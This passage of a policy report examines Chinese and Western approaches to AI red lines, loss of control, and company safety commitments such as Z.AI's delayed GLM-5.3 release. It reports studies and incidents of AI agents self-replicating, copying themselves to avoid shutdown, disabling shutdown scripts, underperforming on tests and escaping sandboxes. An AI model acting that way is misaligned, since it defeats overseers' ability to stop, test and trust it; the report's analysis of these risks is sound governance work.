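The Shanghai signatories were closer to Chinese policy than earlier ones. The list IDAIS published includes two staff members of CAICT, MIIT's think tank, and two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, took part in the meeting but is not listed as a signatory.

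A fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on two dangers the scientists thought were close. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises their warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. It reports three priorities, which serve to limit damage as much as to keep models from crossing red lines: protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on frontier models and improving evaluation.

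### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call* began in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly. Two non-profit organisations, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, manage it. They asked governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed.

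Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are among the individual signatories. The Chinese organisations that signed include BAAI, Beijing-AISI, Z.AI and the Shanghai AI Research Institute. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a separate body, is not listed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but their companies did not. Z.AI is the only company on the list that builds frontier models. Its signature sets it apart from its American competitors, but does not commit it to any particular limit on its models.

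The campaign deliberately does not endorse any specific red line, but its examples of forbidden uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Its examples of forbidden systems include AI that can replicate without authorisation and AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

The organisers hoped that governments would endorse a first set of lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, clarify them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and begin treaty negotiations or pass a UN resolution by December. The organisers have had more success keeping the subject under discussion, holding six workshops in five countries within six months. The same six dangers came up at each workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and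 harm to children. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also covers human rights and AI that controls critical infrastructure. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* lists red lines among the Geneva meeting's priorities.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement demanded in the call. Agreeing on six subjects is much easier than agreeing on where to draw the line within each. The line is hard to draw even for self-replication, which was on the first list and looks like one of the more concrete dangers.

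### Has AI crossed the self-replication line?

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed the red line of self-replication. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested agents based on two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. They told each agent to copy itself and then did not intervene. They counted an attempt as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five, and neither ever refused.

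OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk for their own, generally stronger models. Pan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their agent software, which made the models plan in more detail. The companies had also mainly tested individual skills needed for replication, while the Fudan team tested the whole task.

A follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. One of the successful models had only 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion. The team also saw an agent copy itself without being told to when it discovered, during an unrelated task, that people intended to shut it down.

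In July 2025, by contrast, Chen and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory concluded that none of the 18 models they assessed had crossed a red line for any risk. Those models included the same versions of Qwen and Llama that the Fudan team had tested first.

The two verdicts are compatible because the tests measured different things. The Fudan team tested whether a system could make a working copy of itself when told to. In the Shanghai framework, the red line is an intolerable outcome, so the ability to copy is not enough to cross it. A model that copies itself on request, on equipment researchers provided, has not escaped human control.

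Researchers at the laboratory have since tried to measure the tendency separately from the ability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave agents realistic jobs, such as keeping an online service fast as demand changed. An agent could reasonably add copies of itself to handle the load, but nobody told it to. The researchers counted how often each agent made more copies than the job required and combined the results in a score:

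Risk score = share of trials with any copying × (½ × share of trials with too many copies + ½ × total copies, rescaled from 0 to 1)

| Model | Trials with copying | Trials with too many copies | Copies in ten trials | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 66 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0.05 |

Claude made only the copies the job required, while Qwen always made too many. Both would appear equally dangerous in a test that recorded only successful copying. More than half of the 21 models in the study strongly tended to copy themselves excessively. Some became more restrained when they reasoned before acting.

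These results are more worrying than the mostly green ratings of July 2025, but making too many copies on a system that an agent is supposed to manage is closer to waste than to escape. In the laboratory's February 2026 update, Chen and colleagues describe a case that comes closer to escape. When an outside process kept removing an agent's copies, the agent first tried adding more and then set up a separate service.

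The verdict on Qwen2.5-72B therefore depends on the definition:

| Definition | Verdict on Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|
| Beijing statement: able to copy itself without human approval and assistance | Probably crossed, since it needed no help |
| Fudan: makes a live, separate copy after an instruction to do so | Crossed |
| Shanghai framework: environment, threat source and ability combine in an intolerable outcome | Not crossed |
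| Zhang and colleagues: makes more copies than its job requires | Highest risk score, but no red line |

The Fudan experiments revealed an ability that the companies' tests had missed. But the first paper's title overstates the result if readers take the red line to mean that AI can spread against people's wishes. The overstatement stems partly from the Beijing statement, which forbids the ability itself. Read literally, the statement also rules out an agent that could safely add two copies of itself to keep a hospital's website running. A more useful line would forbid copying that the operator has not authorised, especially when the agent is evading shutdown. Testers would then have to establish what the operator had authorised, which is harder than counting copies.

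The announcement that AI had crossed a "red line" also had little visible effect. There is no public record of Alibaba or Meta withdrawing either model.

### The arguments for red lines

A prohibition is attractive mainly because it is clear. Officials only have to establish whether the forbidden behaviour occurred, whereas if they weigh benefits against dangers, a company can always promise larger benefits.

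Rivals may also accept red lines more easily than a full set of rules. China and the United States disagree about censorship, export controls and who should lead in AI, but neither would gain from a pandemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help. The *Global Call* describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. It cites the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties, both negotiated during the Cold War, and the later ban on chemical weapons. Under that ban, inspectors oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

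These precedents are better evidence that states can reach an agreement than that the agreement will work. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a vast secret weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors who could have found it. The chemical weapons ban is the better model, but AI models would be harder to control than shells, which inspectors can count and burn. A dangerous model can be copied in minutes, and its owner may not know what it can do.

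### The arguments against them

The Fudan dispute illustrates the objection that red lines are vague. Making them precise creates another problem, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study whose participants were divided on red lines. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger. A ban on "self-improvement" might cover ordinary software that makes programs run faster. A limit on benchmark scores would avoid this, but a model could be dangerous below the limit or harmless above it.

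Supporters can answer that a government could forbid the outcome in general terms and use several precise tests as warnings, as the Venice statement proposes. Laws against "dangerous" driving work similarly, since police can measure speed while a court decides what was dangerous. This is a good answer within one country, but China and the United States have no court that both would trust to settle a disputed case.

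*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that rules about particular outputs are always reactive, because regulators add a prohibition only after a new kind of harm appears. It proposes defining danger by the patterns of reasoning that produce harmful outputs instead. This criticism applies well to lists of forbidden chatbot answers but less well to the Beijing statement, which forbids broad classes of ability and action. Rules about reasoning would also require a reliable way to find out how a model reasons.

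Some critics of red lines want more than prohibitions. Zeng Yi signed both the Beijing statement and the *Global Call*, but his slides for *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* describe a move from preventing risks to "optimizing symbiosis" between people and machines. The two aims are compatible, and red lines would still be useful if AI did not develop the concern for people that he hopes for.

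The lack of enforcement is the most serious problem. In 2021 all the members of UNESCO, including China, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, yet Chinese police continued to use facial recognition on a very large scale. An unenforced norm still gives critics a public standard to cite and a government a reason to refuse a reckless project, but it gives little reassurance to a rival who suspects cheating. Each side would need some way to check the other's compliance. But Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, considers it naive to expect verification to take politics out of the technology entirely, and counts where to place red lines among the political questions.

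### What governments have adopted

No Chinese or Western government appears to have adopted a red line for frontier models, meaning a defined capability or behaviour at which the law requires a developer to stop. These governments have adopted narrower or weaker limits.

The EU AI Act's binding prohibitions cover uses such as social scoring, so a company could train a model that is extremely good at hacking without violating them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out which AI risks would be unacceptable, according to Longterm Wiki's *Computer Weekly*, a summary of press coverage. The agreement itself set no limits. In China, TC260's bottom line is advisory and does not specify a capability.

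The clearest red line on which China and the United States agree concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that people should keep control over decisions to use them. This is a prohibition, with no exception for a well-tested AI system. It restricts how the two armed forces use AI but not which models developers can build, and it does not provide for inspectors.

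In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts proposed extending the principle, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that their ideas include red lines around nuclear systems, human control over major cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

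Later that month, Xi met Donald Trump in Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments were holding talks on AI even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement. Such a line could help the two governments manage an accident, but it would not commit either of them to stopping a dangerous model beforehand.

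## Loss of control and the meaning of human control

On his visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that "AI must be kept under human control". Chinese ministries have used similar words since at least 2021, and almost nobody disagrees. But Lee asks whose control Xi means. A company could satisfy one meaning of human control by adding an off switch and still be far from satisfying another.

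### Three kinds of control

An operator controls a running system if they can see what it is doing, overrule it and switch it off. A developer controls a model's goals if training has given it the intended ones and it keeps to them when nobody is monitoring it. A state controls a technology if it can decide who builds and uses the technology and limit its effects on society.

Each kind of control can fail while the others still work. If a bank's invoice-paying agent hides its mistakes to improve its record, the developer has failed to control its aims, although the bank can still switch it off. Another agent might be honest but pay invoices faster than staff can check them, leaving the bank with little operator control. If criminals download the same model and use it for fraud, every copy may obey its user, but the state has lost control of the effects.

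"Loss of control" usually means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, which covers the first two kinds. The meaning of the Chinese term, *shikong* (失控), is less settled. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS), found no definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. It explains that control, in general usage, means keeping something within bounds, which requires people to assess it accurately and correct its course. Loss of control then has two dimensions: the thing stops behaving as its rules or people's wishes require, or people lose the ability to manage it. Both differ somewhat from the state's control over a technology, which is prominent in official documents.

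### Which kind the Chinese texts mean

| Text | Main content | Whose control |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Weapon systems should stay under human control | The operator's |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Users keep the final say; developers improve their ability to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour | The operator's |
| TC260's framework 3.0, entry on unreliable safety mechanisms | Poor alignment in training leaves a model unable to absorb safety rules | The developer's |
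| TC260's framework 3.0, principle on loss of control | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Mainly the state's |
| Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 | Stronger Party leadership and tighter governance of data and online information | The state's |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | AI should "always remain under human control" | Not specified |

Xi's wording fits all three meanings, which makes it useful in diplomacy. In Washington he also called for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. This suggests he was thinking at least partly of what people do with the technology.

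The guidelines on agents are the most practical of these texts. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The guidelines thus treat loss of control as another engineering fault that a company can find and repair.

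This approach works for an agent that misunderstands an instruction, but it is less reliable for one that conceals what it is doing, because the operator then has no reason to press the stop button. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied methods from safety engineering to an imagined coding agent at a frontier laboratory and found that a valid intervention can also fail because monitoring or the response is too slow. An operator's control over a fast and capable agent therefore depends on the developer having given the agent roughly the right aims.

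### Loss of control in Framework 3.0

TC260 has described loss of control in every version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In 2024 it wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with people for control. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

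In the 2026 version, TC260 keeps the principle and names runaway behaviour by agents as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. The same principle covers people who deliberately abuse AI, a problem that needs different remedies. The principle sets out what the state should build but doesn't explain how a developer can tell whether a model's aims are safe. TC260 also calls for active research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks, which implies that it thinks no such rules exist yet.

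The preface discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which can then do the same work faster. TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" of this kind. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can predict and control. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the framework's English release was clearly aimed at Western readers. That may be true, but the warning is just as strong in Chinese, unlike CnAISDA's call for thresholds.

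The most specific passage is a box on "unintended autonomous behaviour". Citing industry reports, TC260 describes three kinds of incident:

- After a user told a model to shut down, it changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task.
- A model that recognised a test deliberately performed worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a more favourable assessment.
- A model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment and into real systems outside.

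TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. Unreliable tests are an especially serious problem for TC260's own approach. If a model could complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks but completes only 15 per cent when it recognises a test, the concealment that makes it dangerous may also lead an assessor to give it a low risk grade.

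The box contains no results from TC260's own tests, and most of the incidents it describes resemble ones that Western companies and researchers had already made public. The box is still an important change from 2024, when TC260 discussed loss of control as something a future AI might cause. TC260 now also describes early signs of it in existing models.

### How CAICT ranked the risk

CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, had reached a more relaxed conclusion less than a year earlier. In its report of 24 November 2025, CAICT accepts that artificial general intelligence could escape human control but rates this a "medium-low" priority. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranks risks by the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology behind it.

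| Priority | Kind of risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks that already appear in current systems (no examples given) | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in general AI | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or with limited effects | Little threat so far |

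The ranking depends heavily on how one combines the three factors. Suppose data leaks are 90 per cent likely in a given year and would do 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would do 10,000 units. The expected harm is 0.9 units from data leaks and 10 units from loss of control, so loss of control should rank first. CAICT's order makes sense only if CAICT thinks loss of control is much less likely than this, or if it does not let extreme severity outweigh a low probability.

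CAICT may also be counting the immaturity of general AI twice. The risk gets a lower priority because general AI is unlikely to escape control soon, which is largely due to the technology's immaturity, and then immaturity lowers the priority again.

The ranking is easiest to defend as a guide to what to work on now. A regulator with few staff can reasonably deal with today's leaks first and return to a distant danger later, provided there is enough warning. CAICT does ask for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But if good tests and emergency plans take five years to develop, a low chance of disaster within two years is a poor reason to delay them.

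The report carries some weight because, according to Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, its four authors are affiliated with CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. Ding also shows that CAICT's testing had narrowed. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's appetite for power and hostility to humanity, but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination.

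CAICT does not appear to have published a new ranking since. In February 2026 it widened its benchmark again to include deception and loss of control, which suggests that it now considers these worth testing. Two incidents have also weakened the reasoning behind the old ranking, because CAICT's own criteria give high priority to a severe risk that already appears in current systems. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and in August it emerged that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had got around the restrictions of a test environment. (The Straits Times says the environment belonged to the British AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American organisation.)

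CAICT could fairly answer that neither incident involved general AI or did catastrophic damage, but this answer shows that "loss of control" is too broad for a single rank. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works and sorted 12 scenarios from them by how much harm they would do and how hard that harm would be to stop. The mildest degree, "deviation", causes some harm but falls short of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The Kimi and Hugging Face incidents were probably deviations. CAICT could rank deviations near the top of its list and strict loss of control lower down without contradicting itself.

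### The range of Chinese expert opinion

Some of China's best-known scientists are much more worried than CAICT. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao as warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and calling for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin also co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* with Bengio, Hinton and others, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

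These are serious people with access to the leadership, but there are fewer of them than the number of statements suggests, since Yao, Xue, Zhang and Zeng also signed the Beijing red lines and the *Global Call*. MIRI, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has reason to quote the most worried experts. Neither the statements nor MIRI's quotations show what a typical Chinese AI researcher thinks.

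Officials seem to be more confident. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), also from Reuters, describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as "a powerful but governable technology". They can hold this view and still plan for loss of control, since governments often prepare for disasters they don't expect. But their confidence is mostly in the state's control, and a government that is very good at disciplining companies may still have no way of knowing whether a model is hiding its abilities.

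Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks American companies discuss. He said developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance. His doubt is reasonable, since weaker models can do less damage, but developers can prepare for a danger without creating it first. Kimi K3 also suggests that the gap with American AI is smaller than Xu assumes. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, already describes agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy".

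### Autonomy and misalignment in Western policies

Western scaling policies are mostly about the developer's control, since they deal with dangers such as sabotage by AI and models that evade human control. They hardly cover the state's kind of control, because a company can change how it trains its own model but has little power over the rest of society.

The companies' policies also set out what they must do about the danger. If a model reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, the company would need safeguards during development, whereas TC260 asks for attention and vigilance. Anthropic's limited duty to delay also depends on how much of the company's research a model can do. The companies can rewrite these promises, but the promises specify who has to act and roughly when.

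The Western definitions are not much clearer than the Chinese ones. Google DeepMind's early-warning level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances) applies when the company cannot rule out that a model significantly undermines human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this wording "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would determine whether the level applies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* adds that published frameworks can leave outsiders unable to verify who is responsible for what.

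Apollo Research argues that methods for measuring capabilities are not yet mature enough to support systematic governance. For now, it recommends that companies and governments look at where a system is used, which tools it has and what it may do without permission. TC260 takes a similar approach, grading applications by the setting in which they are used and warning about agents with excessive permissions. Limits on setting, tools and permissions work even if nobody knows the agent's goals, but they are weaker against a model that finds its own way around them, as TC260's box describes.

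The term "loss of control" also appears in Western law and regulation. Apollo Research finds it in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The closest Chinese equivalents to these documents are the guidelines on agents and TC260's advisory framework.

### Does China take the risk seriously?

Western commentators have often claimed that China is not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that general AI is coming and will change everything. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several experts long insisted on this. The claim is easier to judge if we separate what Chinese institutions write from what they require and fund.

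Chinese institutions do write about loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about it in the second version of TC260's framework, and the third version goes further. Xi has put human control at the centre of his remarks on AI. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report co-led by Zeng Yi. The report proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models. Yet official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, and AI Safety in China concludes that experts, rather than top leaders, were still driving the discussion at the conference.

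Duties are much more limited. The guidelines on agents deal more with everyday failures than with models that deceive their testers. TC260's 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies do not cover loss of control. Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments. 央广网 reports that Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media in September 2026 that the lack of regular professional testing of safety guardrails was among the gaps China urgently needed to fill. His statement is useful evidence because an official has little reason to exaggerate the shortcomings of his own system.

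After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but such channels can fail when needed. Thorbecke recalls that during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, Beijing declined a call from the Pentagon on an existing crisis line.

The evidence on staff is mixed. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peking University and others have active research groups. A Tsinghua team has proposed a way to predict loss-of-control behaviour before it occurs, as the technology site 机器之心 reported within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. But CnAISDA had no visible staff of its own in mid-2025, and Lee judges that China's frontier-risk community has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Funding is the hardest to assess because published figures do not separate research on loss of control from other spending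 on *anquan*, which may go to censorship or ordinary cybersecurity.

The sceptics are therefore wrong about awareness but largely right about enforceable duties. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed narrowing this gap with a "safety valve", a law giving the State Council explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict criteria to prevent abuse. The Party could probably order a Chinese laboratory to stop without such a law, so its main benefit would be to settle in advance who decides and on what evidence. To write those rules, legislators would first need a definition of loss of control, which Tsinghua's researchers could not find.

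## Company commitments and the release of open-weight models

Chinese rules on generative AI deal mainly with content, so developers largely decide for themselves how to handle hacking ability, weapons knowledge and loss of control. They have signed general safety pledges since 2024, and in 2026 several changed how they trained or released a model because of its risks. Many also publish their models' weights, which limits what they can do about dangers they discover later.

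### The Industry Alliance commitments

In December 2024, CAICT announced AI Safety Commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, whose secretariat it provides. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, Baidu and Huawei signed too. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more transparent and carry out safety research.

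AI Frontiers finds that these promises closely mirror the international ones made in Seoul earlier that year. The two sets are very similar on testing and transparency, but AGORA's summary lists no counterpart to the central Seoul promise, which is to withhold a model if the developer cannot keep its risk below a threshold. A company could therefore keep every promise in the summary and still release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

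In July 2025 CAICT, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others presented an expanded version of the Alliance's commitments that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. Seven months after signing the first version, DeepSeek and other companies also described how they had carried it out.

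Zhipu AI (Z.AI) was the only Chinese company to join the Seoul commitments at first. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit and that their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. MLex (2025) reported that by February 2025 the British government had added more Chinese companies to the list, including MiniMax.

Signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit that month. Ten months later, METR listed twelve published policies, none from a Chinese company. France's Mistral AI, which had signed in Seoul, was also missing. The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026 does not meet this commitment, because it gives general advice to developers and does not bind Z.AI to anything.

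### What the companies disclose

Z.AI and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes their filings as a new way to see how major Chinese developers present safety. A company has a strong reason to be accurate in a prospectus, because investors can take action if it misleads them. But a prospectus is about risks to the business, and investors need to know much more about possible regulatory fines than about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

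DeepSeek may have evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a South China Morning Post report of such an evaluation, but the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not establish the evaluation's scope or date. Chang and Hsiao attribute the secrecy partly to Beijing's caution, which encourages companies to keep information about AI risks to themselves.

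A private evaluation can help DeepSeek decide what to release, but other developers cannot learn from it and outsiders cannot tell what DeepSeek was testing for. The report describes risks to "public safety and social stability", which might mean help with biological weapons or the political content that regulators already police. The ambiguity of *anquan* therefore makes it unclear whether DeepSeek has tested for frontier risks in the Western sense.

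Companies also lose marks for secrecy in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which relies heavily on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.AI, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI all received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The main gap was between the top three companies, all American, and the rest, which included both American and Chinese companies.

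The index can miss good work that a company does not publish, but crediting unseen work would reward companies for claims nobody could check. Chinese companies must obey binding rules, but these cover only content, so they are a weak reason for companies not to have voluntary policies. A more serious problem is that one grade combines very different things. Meta had a published policy with capability thresholds and DeepSeek did not, yet both received a D. The grades help show which companies explain themselves, but they are a poor guide to which model is more dangerous.

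### ByteDance's safety departments

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reorganised its safety work twice in 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) reports that the company set up a top-level department in August. In October, Seed, ByteDance's model development unit, created its own Alignment & Preparedness department. A state-backed newspaper called Seed the first Chinese frontier laboratory with a separate department for this work.

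Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) reports that ByteDance Seed's new department for large-model safety and alignment took over the company's Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat. Its tasks include writing rules for how models should behave, training models to follow them, and monitoring risks. It will also work on preventing models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a danger that content rules hardly cover.

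Seed advertised for ten more researchers and promised its safety department computing power comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). If Seed keeps this promise, it will address Zhou Bowen's complaint that safety research gets too little computing power. Seed's motive is as much commercial as protective, because it regards safety and alignment as abilities that will determine whether customers can use its models on a large scale. This is the argument that security is a condition of development.

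The department's authority is less clear than its resources. Its head, Yan Lin, reports to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed, so the person who receives warnings about a model is also responsible for finishing it. This arrangement is also common in Western companies. Seed plans to seek independent testing, but it has not announced a capability threshold or said whether the department can delay a release.

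### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI went further by holding back the weights of a finished model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would delay their release for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company used the time to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

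The scores in Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, show the reason for the concern. The last column shows the best score among the leading American models in the same comparison.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, with six hours for each | 39 | 130 | 293 |

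Z.AI deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but wrote that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company wanted the model to be better at discovering flaws but did not intend its ability to exploit them to more than double.

GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another group with enough computing power and a similar training method could have made much the same improvement. Testing an open-weight model only as released can therefore miss dangers that someone else will add through further training within months.

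Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above US$10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service. That condition affects large cloud companies but not criminal groups, which would be unlikely to respect a licence anyway.

The delay shows that a Chinese developer will accept a commercial cost because of a dangerous capability. But it was not quite an if-then commitment, because Z.AI announced the length of the delay before it had finished the tests. The model card does not describe the safety evaluation or specify what result would have kept the weights private.

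The value of a two-week delay depends on how quickly defenders can fix flaws. Suppose the security partners find 50 serious flaws in a widely used program, and its maintainers can fix two a day. They will have fixed 28 in two weeks, leaving 22 for attackers to look for with the same model. The maintainers would need 25 days to fix them all, and users would need more time to install the fixes. A better rule would tie the release to progress on fixes instead of a date.

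OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.AI's controls temporary and the American ones permanent. Z.AI could not have kept its controls after publishing the weights, and it acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model.

### Kimi's limits on offensive hacking

Moonshot AI tried to solve this problem by making the model itself less able to carry out attacks. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material and from the simulated tasks the model practised on. The model kept its general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, it scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot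 curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

The method suits open-weight models because its effect remains after someone downloads the weights. An attacker can often remove a model's refusals with little training, because the model still has the underlying knowledge. If the model never learned that knowledge, the attacker has to collect suitable data and train the model on it.

The effect was modest, though. The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it still completed about four in five tasks and did better than its predecessor, which Moonshot had already released. General coding skill probably explains much of the model's remaining ability, because someone who understands how a program works can often see how to break it. A model may therefore still be able to work out how to hack a program after developers have removed its specialist knowledge of hacking.

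Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This resembles a threshold that rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model. It is also unclear whether the frontier includes closed models. If it does, a new open model could be well behind the best closed models and still be the strongest tool available to a criminal, who would have trouble registering for the closed ones. It would be better to compare a new model with what an unvetted attacker can already get.

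### The case for open weights as safety

Chinese developers often present openness as a contribution to safety. One argument is that outsiders can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, look inside it and test modified versions. Much of the Chinese research on AI safety depends on this access. Shanghai AI Laboratory built SafeWork-R1 from Alibaba's open weights, and the Fudan team used open models from Alibaba and Meta to show that agents could copy themselves. Researchers who rely on a closed model must accept the developer's terms, and the model's refusals may hide the ability they want to measure.

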